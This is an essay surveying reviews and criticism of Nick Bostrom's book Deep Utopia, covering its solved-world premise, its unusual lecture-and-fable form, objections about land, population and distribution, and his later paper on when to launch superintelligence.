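# Reviews and criticism of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

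## What does Deep Utopia argue, and who reviewed it?

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* is a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about what people would live for if artificial intelligence had solved all their practical problems. Ideapress published it on 27 March 2024. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in April 2024. He was already well known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about how machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control, whereas *Deep Utopia* considers what happens if AI goes well.

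On his web page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology that follow. He calls the result a solved world. Human labour becomes obsolete, and at technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the technological capability possible, people can also redesign human nature. Bostrom asks of this world, "What do we do all day?"

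Bostrom reaches this scenario by extrapolation, in a passage that Brian Clegg quotes in his Popular Science Books review, *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom writes that technology lets people do more with less effort, and that at the end of this trend "we can accomplish everything with no effort". He adds that superintelligence could soon take humanity the rest of the way. This is a weak forecast, since a trend need not continue to its limit, but it adequately defines the case he wants to examine.

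### Five utopias and two kinds of redundancy

Bostrom builds up to the extreme case through five utopias, each of which removes a burden that the previous one left in place. Daniel S. Smith lists them in order in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on a Times of Israel blog. The first is a utopia of governance and culture, where people live under good institutions, whether feminist, Marxist or of some other kind. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most older utopian writing stops about there, in a world where people still fall ill but everyone gets good free health care.

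In the post-scarcity utopia, resources are plentiful, though people still have to work to put them to use. In the post-work utopia, machines do that work, and nobody has to sell their labour. Smith adds that some people might keep working for status, because status stays scarce however rich everyone becomes.

The post-instrumental utopia removes the need for all practical effort, not just jobs. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In this utopia, his teeth would be clean before he noticed, and a pill or nanobots (microscopic robots) would keep him fit. The last is the plastic utopia, a post-instrumental society in which people can also reshape their bodies, minds and desires at will. They could learn a skill by having a machine edit their brains, and drop it the same way when they no longer needed it.

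Reviewers use the labels slightly differently. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* uses "post-scarcity" for a world where AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which is already the post-work utopia on Smith's list.

The early stages are also less remote than their names suggest. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were sausages and cheese fell from the sky. In his interview feature for The Independent, *AI and the meaning of life*, Anthony Cuthbertson (2024) points out that anyone with a full fridge and a delivery app more or less lives there. According to Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom says in his opening chapter that a good share of the world's population already has some version of abundance.

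Bostrom calls the post-work stage "shallow redundancy", when the economy no longer needs people's paid work but other human effort is still useful. A translator whose job a machine now does better, faster and for less money loses her wage and whatever purpose she found in the work. But running every morning still makes her fitter, practising the cello still improves her playing, and her children still need her.

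Humans might keep a few jobs for a while. Calum Chace, an AI writer who reviewed the book on his own site, mentions two kinds that Bostrom considers: work that customers want a conscious being to do, and work that only someone with moral status can do. Machines would take over these jobs too if they were conscious.

Bostrom's remedy for the loss of paid work is a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares people for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation rather than employment. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds this part of the book "especially poignant and persuasive" and values its historical examples of people who lived well without jobs. Hammerton reports, however, that Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a "relatively superficial" problem.

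Deep redundancy is the condition in which no human effort serves any practical purpose, including exercise, study and raising children. Hammerton cites the book's example of nanobots that condition the body during sleep. With them, the translator's morning run would no longer do anything for her health, and brain editing would make her cello practice unnecessary too. Davis draws out a more troubling implication for parenting. If an AI nanny would raise the child better, a parent who insists on doing it personally is always causing the child some harm.

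According to Davis, Bostrom argues that many of the things we believe we do for their own sake depend heavily on being useful, and become less appealing when they no longer help anyone. This is his reply to the natural answer that people run because they like running. His argument seems right about parenting but less clear about running.

Reviewers differ over how much deep redundancy takes away. Chace describes a state in which no task is worth doing, not even pastimes. Hammerton makes only the much weaker claim that AI could do almost everything better. A person may still have reason to do something that a machine does better. The Economist notes, for example, that interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But few people ever played chess for a practical result, so its survival is little evidence about activities that people took up because they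 were useful.

Bostrom is generally optimistic about life after deep redundancy. He expects intense pleasure and beauty, and he thinks AI could supply what he calls artificial purpose by setting people tasks and challenges so they have something to strive for. He also offers a theory in which a life can have meaning without producing anything of value.

### Why ask the question now?

Hammerton quotes two reasons from the book's opening pages, one of them practical. Bostrom writes that "our civilization looks to be approaching a critical juncture", at which people will make large choices about the kind of future they want, and that they will choose better if they have thought about it beforehand.

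The other reason is methodological. Bostrom compares the solved world to a "philosophical particle accelerator", an extreme setting in which to study the basic constituents of human values. He removes need, scarcity and fixed human nature to see what we would still value. In ordinary life, exercise is pleasant, hard and good for you, so it is difficult to tell which of these a person cares about. If exercise had no health benefit, it would be easier to tell.

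The practical reason holds only if a solved world is possible and not too far off, but the comparison with an accelerator doesn't depend on either condition. A reader who finds the scenario absurd can still learn something from it about the life they have. The Kirkus Reviews review of *Deep Utopia* treats the book roughly this way, calling the scenario "clearly hypothetical" and quoting Bostrom's joke that "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe".

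Hammerton thinks both reasons are excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to either. The book has no reminders of them and no conventional conclusion, so many readers may finish it unsure why deep redundancy deserved so many pages. The complaint is fair, and it applies more strongly to the accelerator, because an experiment's results need to be recorded.

Some reviewers see a further motive for the book. Chace says Bostrom wrote it to lift some of the gloom around AI, perhaps including gloom he had caused himself. Davis connects the book with Bostrom's worry, voiced in interviews, that the public is turning too far against AI.

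### The reviews

The warmest review came from Kirkus, an American book-trade magazine. Its reviewer gave the book a star, called Bostrom "a marvelously energetic prose stylist" and found most of the text accessible and thought-provoking. But the reviewer thought Bostrom might be "taking optimism a bit far" in supposing that a society with the greatest possible technological capability would also be a very good one.

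The Economist ran its article while the book was new, and the Australian paper The Nightly later republished it. It is more an essay on the economics of the idea than a judgement on the book, and its writer ends without settling how long people could stay happy moving from one passion to the next. The republished text mistakenly credits Bostrom's previous book with the estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of being wiped out within a century. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave that figure in *The Precipice* (2020) as the risk of existential catastrophe.

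Tibor Fischer was less persuaded in his Spectator review, *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (22 June 2024). He admired the experiment as "unique, bonkers and daring" but said it did not work because Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one volume. He thought the speculation was intelligent, but "you don't go home with anything".

Hammerton's review, dated 4 November 2024, is the only one discussed here from an academic philosophy journal. He concludes that the book is ambitious and a timely contribution to debates about AI, but warns that anyone hoping for the power and focus of *Superintelligence* will be disappointed. He would also have liked Bostrom to push towards more definite answers to the philosophical questions.

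Most of the other reviewers are bloggers, several of whom had followed Bostrom's work for years. Alexander's review is the longest of the blog reviews, and a podcast released an audio version on 1 November 2024. He enjoyed the prose and called the fictional framing a good, if weird, decision, but his doubts grew as he went on. He suspected that sport and religion, two sources of purpose Bostrom relies on, would not survive the technology in the book, and he wanted stories set inside a deep utopia to show that anyone could live there.

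The economist Robin Hanson's review, *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* in Overcoming Bias, is shorter and less favorable. He found Bostrom engaging, "though not concisely" so, and had trouble caring about the central question. If the future holds creatures vastly more capable than us, Hanson would rather know what they will do than what someone like himself might do among them. Davis, a senior editor at Arena, has much the same complaint, though she likes the prospect far more and says she wants to be a post-human when she grows up. She finds it odd that Bostrom, a founder of the transhumanist movement, never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity.

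Peter McCluskey published his review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, on his blog Bayesian Investor on 23 April 2024 and posted it on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that Bostrom's utopia is technically feasible, and finds the vision intellectually encouraging but short on emotional force. He predicts that nearly all readers will think the book too long, and suggests reading only the Tuesday and Wednesday chapters.

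Chace was instead frustrated that a book meant to cheer people up about AI contains surprisingly little about how good life might become. He points to Bostrom's own "Letter from Utopia" (2008) as proof that Bostrom can write about this. Still, Chace thought the jokes and epigrams made the book worth reading. Clegg, writing in April 2024, gave it three stars out of five and called it a "magnificent failure". He did not enjoy reading it but was glad he had. Smith recommends it as a thought-provoking place to start on the subject, but objects that Bostrom mostly neglects class.

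Large newspapers seem to have covered the book less. Peter Coy wrote a New York Times opinion column about it on 5 April 2024, headlined "If A.I. Takes All Our Jobs, Will It Also Take Our Purpose?". Hanson opens his post with extracts from two reviews he does not name. In one, probably Coy's column, the writer thinks Bostrom chose "smartly" in imagining an AI that does exactly what people ask. The Independent published Cuthbertson's interview on 20 April, a feature about Bostrom's ideas rather than a review.

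The Effective Altruism Forum seems to have no long review of Deep Utopia. An announcement posted there on publication day repeats the publisher's description, and its few comments include a question about an audiobook and another about how likely Bostrom now thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### Endorsements and awards

The praise on Bostrom's own website is a different kind of evidence. Nine days before publication, the site had three endorsements, presumably from people who had read advance copies. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, wrote only "Wow." Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, called the book "really fun, and important". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz found it brilliant and hilarious. Bostrom discusses Metz's theory of meaning at length, so Metz is an expert reader but not a detached one. Bostrom's later page for *Deep Utopia* has more endorsements, including "Yeah." from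 Elon Musk.

Bostrom also lists awards there. The Information named the book one of its best AI books of 2024, and Kirkus named it one of its best books of the year. He names the Kirkus Prize beside the Kirkus listing but doesn't say that the book won it. The categories of the smaller awards suggest that judges had trouble classifying the book. American Book Fest honoured it as cross-genre nonfiction, and it received a Royal Dragonfly honourable mention for religion and spirituality and a PenCraft award in "Fiction: Intrigue". The listings don't include the judges' reasons, so they add little to the reviews.

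Some of the praise is excerpted from those reviews without important context. Simon & Schuster, the distributor, quotes Clegg on its *Deep Utopia* page as calling the book "One of the strangest … books I've ever read", but omits Clegg's three-star rating and mention of failure. The distributor and Bostrom also both quote The Economist as saying that "this would be put to the test" when an AI utopia arrives. In the excerpt, "this" appears to mean Bostrom's argument, but in the article it means economists' long-held belief that people's wants are unlimited.

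## Does the book's unusual form help or hurt it?

*Deep Utopia* is a philosophy book written as a story about a lecture course. An older, grumpier Nick Bostrom lectures at a university over a week, and each chapter is named after a day. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, gatecrash the lectures and discuss them afterwards at the public baths. Hammerton explains that their conversations open and close many of the chapters, and that other students interrupt the lecturer with questions.

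Bostrom adds handouts that contain some of the more detailed arguments, and he includes a lot of campus comedy. Deans introduce him at absurd length, the lights go out, a fire alarm rings, and the lecture hall's name keeps changing, from Philip Morris to Exxon to Enron.

He also assigns two readings as homework. One is a series of letters from Feodor the Fox to his uncle. Feodor wants to improve the world and recruits a pig to help him work out how. They come up with a scheme but, as Alexander tells it, never really get anywhere. In the other reading, the world's richest man leaves everything to a foundation for the benefit of his cheap space heater because, unlike the people around him, it had improved his life. The trustees can't tell what would benefit a thing with no preferences. They add an AI to the heater, ThermoRex, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end of the week,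 a dean stops the final lecture before Bostrom reaches a conclusion.

### The lectures and the fables

The simplest argument for the book's unusual form is that it keeps people reading. Alexander says it is hard to get anyone through 468 pages of philosophy, and he found the frame story and the animals a nice distraction. Hammerton says the interruptions stop the lectures from reading like stale notes. He expected the format to delight some readers and infuriate others. He was mostly delighted himself, though he called it a "worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment".

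More reviewers admire the prose than the structure. The Kirkus reviewer thinks Bostrom can turn even utilitarianism into "genuinely thrilling reading". Alexander picks out a passage on growing up, in which the future stops looking like a magic veil and becomes "a corridor, lit by fluorescent lights", with a hospital and a morgue at the end. The passage is also part of the argument, because Bostrom is asking whether childhood is more interesting because everything in it is new. He suggests we may miss it for other reasons, such as having had someone to look after us.

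The lectures let Bostrom raise objections through his students. *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, an interview feature by Rhett Morgan in Kirkus Reviews, credits the format with giving him some distance from his own ideas and letting him attack them from several sides. Reviewers disagree about how fair the exchanges are. Fischer compares them with Socratic dialogues, in which a sage usually defeats a series of weak opponents, but thinks Bostrom is unusually generous to his students. Clegg notices some heavy-handed put-downs. The Kirkus reviewer finds the three friends' conversation tiresome after three pages.

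ThermoRex is the most popular of the fictional parts. Fischer calls it a "superb Voltairean conte" (a short satirical tale in the manner of Voltaire) and wants someone to publish it separately for the Christmas market. Its purpose is also clearer. Near the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked them, early on, to disconnect the AI and let it stay a heater. A plastic utopia raises much the same problem for people. If a woman can edit her desires, satisfying the ones she has now doesn't settle what is good for her, because she could have chosen others. Bostrom could have made this point in a paragraph, but the problem is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about words when the trustees have to act on an answer.

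Feodor has fewer defenders. Alexander could draw only "the vaguest of connections" between the letters and the lectures, and Clegg skipped much of them to avoid falling asleep. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, called the animal episodes "pure filler" on steve.blog (2024).

The private jokes are also a drawback. Alexander recognised the philosopher David Pearce behind one of the characters, partly decoded another, and expected a final revelation that the woodland animals were running the whole thing as a simulation. It never came, and he wondered whether he had missed it. Alexander knows Bostrom's work well, so most readers will probably miss more than he did.

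### Length and the missing ending

Fischer calls half the book a light read and the other half "granite-hard seminar fodder". He has nothing against any single part, but he doesn't think they fit together, and he would put the philosophy and the jokes in separate books. Jurvetson complains that Bostrom takes over 500 pages to say what he could have said in under 50. Hammerton predicts that the book's detractors would want it cut to a third of its length, and McCluskey would read only the Tuesday and Wednesday chapters.

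These readers disagree about what to cut. Jurvetson advises skipping the first 118 pages, but those probably include much of Tuesday, one of the two chapters McCluskey would keep. The fox letters are the most likely candidate for cutting, but Alexander says they take up about 50 pages, so a reader who skipped them would still have more than 400 pages left.

A bigger cause of the length is Bostrom's habit of listing every possible answer to a question. Hanson says Bostrom mostly tries to collect as many sensible possibilities as he can, and Jurvetson complains that he surveys answers instead of making predictions. One forum reader, who admitted not reading the book very carefully, thought this method was wrong for the subject because the hard part is making a utopia viscerally compelling, while Bostrom classifies things, as in his long analysis of boredom. Bostrom told Kirkus Reviews that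 he hadn't planned a full book, and that writing it was like "hopping on a wild beast as it runs away".

The ending annoyed even sympathetic readers. Jurvetson, who was less sympathetic, called it "an abrupt oops, out of time". McCluskey thought the dean's interruption might refer to the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford but couldn't work out what it meant. The institute closed the month after the book appeared, so the scene can only reflect earlier trouble with the university.

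Bostrom evidently anticipated the complaint that the book's form obscures its answer, because his students remark that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery". The joke is good, but it doesn't supply the answer. Hammerton regards the lack of a conventional conclusion as another sacrifice to the experimental form, but the form didn't really require it. The three friends who discuss the lectures every day could have ended by saying what they thought they had learned.

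### Could anyone tell a story set in utopia?

Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom wrote the wrong fiction. Alexander reads much of the book as a search for ways of living that would satisfy people who would feel that wireheading was cheating. Wireheading produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain, and it could keep everyone in a deep utopia blissful. Alexander thinks the question is whether we would find a life in utopia satisfying as a story, and Bostrom answers it by analysing what narrative satisfaction means. Alexander would accept that from a philosopher too conventional to write fiction, but Bostrom put several stories in the book, and none of them takes place in utopia or demonstrates his principles.

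He calls this "an important failure" because a story would have been a fair test of the vision in what he calls "Near Mode", thinking about something as concrete and close at hand. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write about people in a deep utopia whose lives we would recognise from the outside as happy and meaningful. He could think of some ingredients, such as sports, communities and ritual, but couldn't picture how everything would fit together in a world without limitations.

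This need not count against Bostrom's view that such lives could be good. A good life can make a poor story, since plots tend to depend on danger and loss, which people sensibly avoid. Alexander himself describes a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, drinks tea and ends the day by the fire with a Jane Austen novel. The man is probably quite happy, but he would make a dull hero. Bostrom similarly writes, in a line Jurvetson quotes, that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people living through them.

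But Alexander wants lives that we can recognise as happy and meaningful, not excitement, and a story would help because its author has to settle details that an essayist can leave open. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, an idea Alexander liked more than anything else in the book. A climber who wants Everest to be truly dangerous might go where no nanobots will rescue her, fall into a crevasse and, as she is dying, shout that she regrets her choice. Bostrom doesn't follow the idea up, but a novelist would have to decide whether anyone comes. A rescue would mean the danger was not quite real, but without one, a society that could easily save her would have let her die. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, though that would also remove some of the danger.

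His own ideas for life in utopia have a related problem. He imagines people leaving their bliss to farm like the Amish, knowing they will go hungry if the corn fails, or forgetting who they are and living as Napoleon for a century. In both cases he gets a story by putting hardship or ignorance back in. Perhaps only stories need these things, or perhaps we think a life is worse without them too, which would be a problem for Bostrom.

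Bostrom had already tried writing from inside utopia in *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008). The reader's possible future self narrates the letter and asks for help in coming into existence. The letter has some beautiful images, but almost nothing happens in it. The narrator keeps apologising for the weakness of language and compares human words for happiness to "arrows shot at the moon". If minds in utopia are that far beyond ours, no human author could pass Alexander's test, and failing it wouldn't be evidence that life there is bad. But this excuse doesn't cover all of *Deep Utopia*. Hanson describes the book as asking how creatures very much like Bostrom might want to live, and we ought to be able to picture an ordinary day for them.

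Bostrom agrees that attractive utopias are hard to imagine. On Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast episode with Spencer Greenberg, he said that people wouldn't want to live in most of the utopias writers have attempted. He compared improving the world to plastic surgery, where removing a wart probably helps, but someone who keeps going eventually looks worse. He suggested that our goals depend on our present situation, so a very different life seems to belong to somebody else. That could explain Alexander's difficulty without making utopia any less good.

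It also shows why a story would have been useful. In the same interview, Bostrom builds his utopia one good at a time, starting with pleasure, then adding the contemplation of beauty and truth, then artificial purpose. Each addition seems welcome, but his plastic surgery example illustrates how such additions can combine into something nobody would want, and a story would let readers judge the result as a whole.

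Still, the missing story is mainly a fault in the book and only weak evidence against its optimism. Bostrom didn't try to write one in this book, and Alexander's trouble imagining one may be a limit of his own imagination. Another forum reader thought the web serial *Worth the Candle* ended with a depiction of utopia that would be hard to improve on.

Bostrom has since suggested that *Deep Utopia* contains a little of what Alexander wanted. He told Kirkus Reviews that the three friends' days of lectures, hot springs and parties could be seen as "a fragment of utopia", a version of what he might want from a world without work. This partly answers Alexander, and conversation is a good activity to show because people would still enjoy it if it had no use. But the friends live with power cuts and officious deans, so at most they show life after paid work has gone. In deep redundancy, a machine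 could put the week's lectures directly into their heads, and Bostrom doesn't show whether they would still attend.

### An experience rather than an argument

Bostrom's general defence is that he meant to explore these questions, not settle them. On Clearer Thinking he said the book is "designed to be an experience" rather than to argue for a thesis, and that he isn't trying to sell utopia. He also described a "secret purpose". If a group, perhaps in an AI lab or a government, ever has to decide what kind of future people want, he would like its members to read the book first. He thinks their answers could depend on the attitude they bring, and he hopes to encourage generosity, open-mindedness and play. This is one reason for the jokes, though he told Kirkus Reviews that he "didn't dumb anything down".

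This defence is a good reply to Jurvetson's demand for predictions, because a forecast wouldn't help such a group decide what to want. It also explains why Bostrom gives no verdict. But Hammerton complained that the book never sets out the point and payoff of the discussion, which Bostrom could have done while leaving every question open. A list of his findings and the unsettled questions would be especially useful to a committee preparing to choose a future. A description of a day in utopia would also help the committee, so the defence makes Alexander's complaint more serious.

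The length is harder to judge. A book that aims to change a reader's frame of mind may need to take its time, but officials with a decision to make are unlikely to finish 500 pages of fables and seminar notes. If the book is an experience, readers' reactions are the best evidence of whether it works, and they varied a great deal. Hammerton mostly relished its playfulness and wit. Clegg compared reading it to "walking through mud" but wanted to continue, more for the satisfaction of finishing than for anything he got out of it. One forum reader gave up in the first chapter because the opening seemed defensive and self-conscious.

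## Can the book fairly assume that alignment, politics and distribution are solved?

Bostrom's premise is demanding. As Hammerton describes it, people have already met the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. The technological challenges include alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The political ones include stopping people from using obedient machines to fight wars or oppress each other. Bostrom adds on his web page that people "make good use" of the new wealth, but he doesn't say there who owns that wealth.

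Reviewers make three different complaints about this assumption and sometimes conflate them. Hanson thinks such a world is too unlikely to be very interesting. The Economist and McCluskey point out that some problems, such as a shortage of land, would remain even if everything went well. Smith fears that believing in this future could do harm now. Bostrom's main reply is that he assumes success so he can ask what comes after it. This answers most of Hanson's complaint but much less of the others.

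### Is a solved world too unlikely to matter?

Hanson finds it "quite unlikely" that creatures like him would long stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world run by far more capable AI. Even after a safe launch, people would have to keep their property and authority for ages while contributing nothing that a machine couldn't do better. One commenter on Hanson's post argued that creatures in a stable ecosystem either contribute to it or count as parasites, and asked what humans would contribute. The comparison is a bit too quick, since pensioners keep their income without working for it, although pensioners can rely on laws made by people much like themselves.

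Davis has a different reason for doubt. She calls it "a fantasy" that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with the biology and desires that evolved on the African savanna, because anyone who lived to see that world would want to change. This is less of a problem for Bostrom, whose plastic utopia lets people change themselves.

McCluskey accepts the book's technological premise but asks whether we are wise enough to create such a utopia, and says Bostrom has no answer. He finds little reassurance in the book that we can get there safely. Still, he sees this as a gap in the book and not a reason to ignore the book, because he thinks it is hard to steer towards a good future if people only study bad ones.

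Bostrom hardly disputes any of this. On Clearer Thinking he named alignment, governance and the ethical treatment of digital minds as obstacles, and said the book "just brackets all of that" to reach the question "What then?" He added that most of our time should go into making sure we get there. In Max Raskin's undated *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he said there do seem to be "big difficulties with alignment", and called this an unfortunate vindication of his earlier work. *New Book Summary*, a reader's newsletter, reports that the book also acknowledges many coordination and governance problems on the way to utopia but leaves them aside.

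This reply is good enough as philosophy, because the comparison with a particle accelerator works however unlikely a solved world is. The odds matter more to Bostrom's practical reason for writing, which is that people may soon have to choose a future. He told Greenberg that, if things go well, we might reach a solved world "perhaps not long after" the transition to machine intelligence, so he takes the prospect seriously. But people sensibly prepare for improbable events when the stakes are high, so even to counter this practical reason Hanson would need to show that a solved world is extremely unlikely, and he gives no estimate.

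It is harder to assume that politics is solved than that alignment is. In the same interview, Bostrom describes alignment as a technical problem that people could solve by being clever, but governance as "a continuous effort by many people". A technical solution might last, but a peaceful government can always go bad later. If people have to keep making this effort, some human work is still useful and people aren't completely redundant. If AI makes the effort for them, they have given up some of the control that Hanson doubts they could keep. Bostrom could accept either result, but the two utopias would be quite different.

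### Land and yachts

The Economist grants the premise but still finds the term "post-scarcity" slightly misleading, because physical resources, most importantly land, would limit even an economy run by superintelligence. AI could make houses almost free to build, but it would not create more coastline. Space travel might add a lot of room, though still a finite amount, and people might have powerful AI for a long time before they left Earth. During that time, housing could absorb much of their new wealth, as it does in rich countries today.

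Positional goods, such as tickets to the most popular events, are a harder case because people value them partly because others lack them, so more production can't make them plentiful. The Economist expects humans to still enjoy outdoing each other even when AI beats everyone. It cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in the 1970s that as a society gets richer, more of what people want is positional. People then spend more time competing for these goods, prices rise, and the goods take up a larger share of the economy.

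Bostrom agrees about positional goods. He gave Greenberg the example of two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first has to add another 20, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Bostrom thinks this kind of rivalry also helps explain why people still work so much, and says that "greed has triumphed over sloth". John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his descendants would need to work only 15 hours a week. The Economist says the average working week in the rich world has fallen from over 60 hours in the late 19th century to under 40.

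He answers that a solved world doesn't have to satisfy every preference. People might still want more money, but they couldn't get it by working if AI did everything better and more cheaply. The book's central question therefore still applies, because someone who wants a bigger yacht can be just as redundant as someone who doesn't.

It also makes distribution more important. Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses and 10,000 families want one. If everyone becomes ten times richer, the price rises and still only 100 families get a house. Today a family without one might work harder and save enough to buy one. After paid work ends, a family's chances depend mainly on what it already owns or what the government gives it. McCluskey says income from capital and land could provide luxury for all if things go well, but even then somebody has to decide who gets the houses on the bay.

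The Economist reports that Bostrom regards some competition as a failure of coordination, where everyone would gain if they all agreed to stop. The yacht owners could agree on a maximum length and spend the money on something else. Each would still be tempted to exceed the limit, so they would need a way to enforce it. The Economist adds that some competition, such as sport, is worth keeping for its own sake. A society would have to decide which contests to end, and the people winning them might object.

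### Population growth

McCluskey raises the same difficulty about population. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In McCluskey's version of the argument, the population of utopia grows until each person's wealth falls back to a level nobody would call utopian.

This can happen even while the economy is growing enormously. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that total wealth grows by 2% a year and population by 3%:

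| Years from start | Total wealth | Population | Wealth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 7 times larger | 19 times larger | 38% |
| 500 | about 20,000 times larger | about 2.6 million times larger | less than 1% |

Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that. Smith quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom says even rapid space colonisation couldn't keep up with "a free-breeding population of uploads". Uploads are human minds running as software, which could copy themselves much faster than people have children.

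Birth rates are now falling in many countries, but a small group that kept having large families, or making copies of themselves, would eventually become most of the population.

Some people would not consider the crowded outcome worse. In the comments on his LessWrong review, McCluskey says that he and Bostrom think total utilitarianism is closer to the best moral theory, though Bostrom told Greenberg that he has no good label for his own views. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so a vast number of modest lives could be better than a small number of rich ones. Still, a universe of modest lives would not be the utopia in the book.

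According to Smith, Bostrom's solution is to control population transnationally. One country acting alone would achieve little, since its neighbours could keep growing and take a larger share of the world's resources. Smith also quotes Bostrom's warning that some steps may have to come before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them".

McCluskey finds Bostrom's treatment of the Malthusian problem too thin. He asks, sarcastically, whether the answer is to cooperate or to wait for Bostrom's next book. He doesn't think Malthus provides a strong argument against utopia, but he complains that Bostrom raises the problem without giving readers enough to judge how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. A population policy would have to set a limit on children, settle whether a copied mind counts as a child, and decide how to handle people who disobey. Each of these decisions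 would affect how pleasant utopia is.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers futures in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He finds three things that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would presumably let a group refuse to compete without being conquered. Assadi argues that it is difficult to see how the world could avoid such a future without at least one of them. If he is right, Bostrom's premise implicitly includes at least one enormous political change.

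On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom suggested that the world would most likely become coordinated at the highest level through the transition to AI, either because one actor became powerful enough to impose its will or because new technology made agreements easier. He could think of few ways to improve coordination much today.

Enforcement could also require a lot of surveillance, especially if people could copy minds in private. Bostrom told Greenberg that he instinctively sides with individuals against the state but is unsure what would make the future go best. He compared a good version of pervasive monitoring to a village where everyone knows everyone else's record, but admitted that such monitoring could become dystopian in obvious ways.

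Bostrom can reasonably assume that some government has dealt with population growth without explaining how it came to power. He is less justified in leaving out what it is like to live under that government's solution. He wrote the book to study questions about value, and one such question is whether life is still good for a couple who want a third child but are not allowed to have one.

### Who would the utopia be for?

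Smith says Bostrom mostly neglects class and asks, "utopia for who?" He doubts that Silicon Valley's elites will share their income with people in Pakistan or Chad, and thinks only a "prozac-addicted optimist" would expect the future to be as good for workers as for Jeff Bezos. This part of his complaint is another claim that the premise is improbable, and Bostrom can give the same reply, that he is asking what life would be like if people did share the wealth.

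Smith has a better point about power. Drawing on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he argues that twentieth-century elites needed employees, soldiers and farmers, but that future elites may need hardly anyone and could abandon the rest. A nurse has leverage when she strikes because the hospital can't run without her. Once a machine can replace her, she loses that leverage along with her job. Bostrom treats redundancy as a problem of purpose, but it would also make it harder for most people to insist on a fair share. They would do better to secure one before they become redundant, but Bostrom's premise skips that period.

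The AI workers in a solved world may be another class to consider. If they could suffer, the human residents might be living much like aristocrats with servants. Smith quotes Aldous Huxley, who wrote that our rights always burden somebody else, and that only machines could carry the burden without troubling our conscience. Machines could do so only if they have no interests. Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that some digital minds will have moral status, but their treatment is one of the problems he sets aside.

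Smith's most serious charge is that people could treat the book as a religion and use its paradise to justify anything done to reach it. He compares them to a suicide bomber who expects to go to heaven. He gives no example of anyone using the book this way, and the objection would apply to almost any hope for a much better world, including a socialist one.

*Deep Utopia* is also unlikely to appeal to fanatics, since Bostrom spends much of it doubting whether people would like utopia. On Clearer Thinking he recommended a "moral parliament", in which a person imagines giving each moral theory delegates in proportion to its probability and having the delegates bargain over what to do. He thinks this makes fanaticism less likely.

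But saying that Bostrom merely assumes success doesn't answer Smith, who worries about how the assumption affects people who believe it. A very large imagined benefit can make very large risks seem acceptable, as it does in a calculation Bostrom has since published.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit people already alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Unlike in *Deep Utopia*, where he assumes that AI is safe, he includes a chance that the launch kills everyone.

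In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how good the future is. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to about 33%.

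Bostrom then considers the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his basic formula gives a wait of about eight months. In more detailed models he often finds it best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

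The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy on its own. In the forum version, he also warns that he has left out important factors, including the interests of future generations. That omission is major because extinction would prevent all of their lives as well as ending ours.

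The paper does address one part of Smith's complaint. Bostrom points out that delay also harms people, and that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. But they gain only if they receive the treatment. He notes that citizens of the leading country, or participants in a successful launch, might benefit more than others, but he leaves these wider questions of distribution outside the paper.

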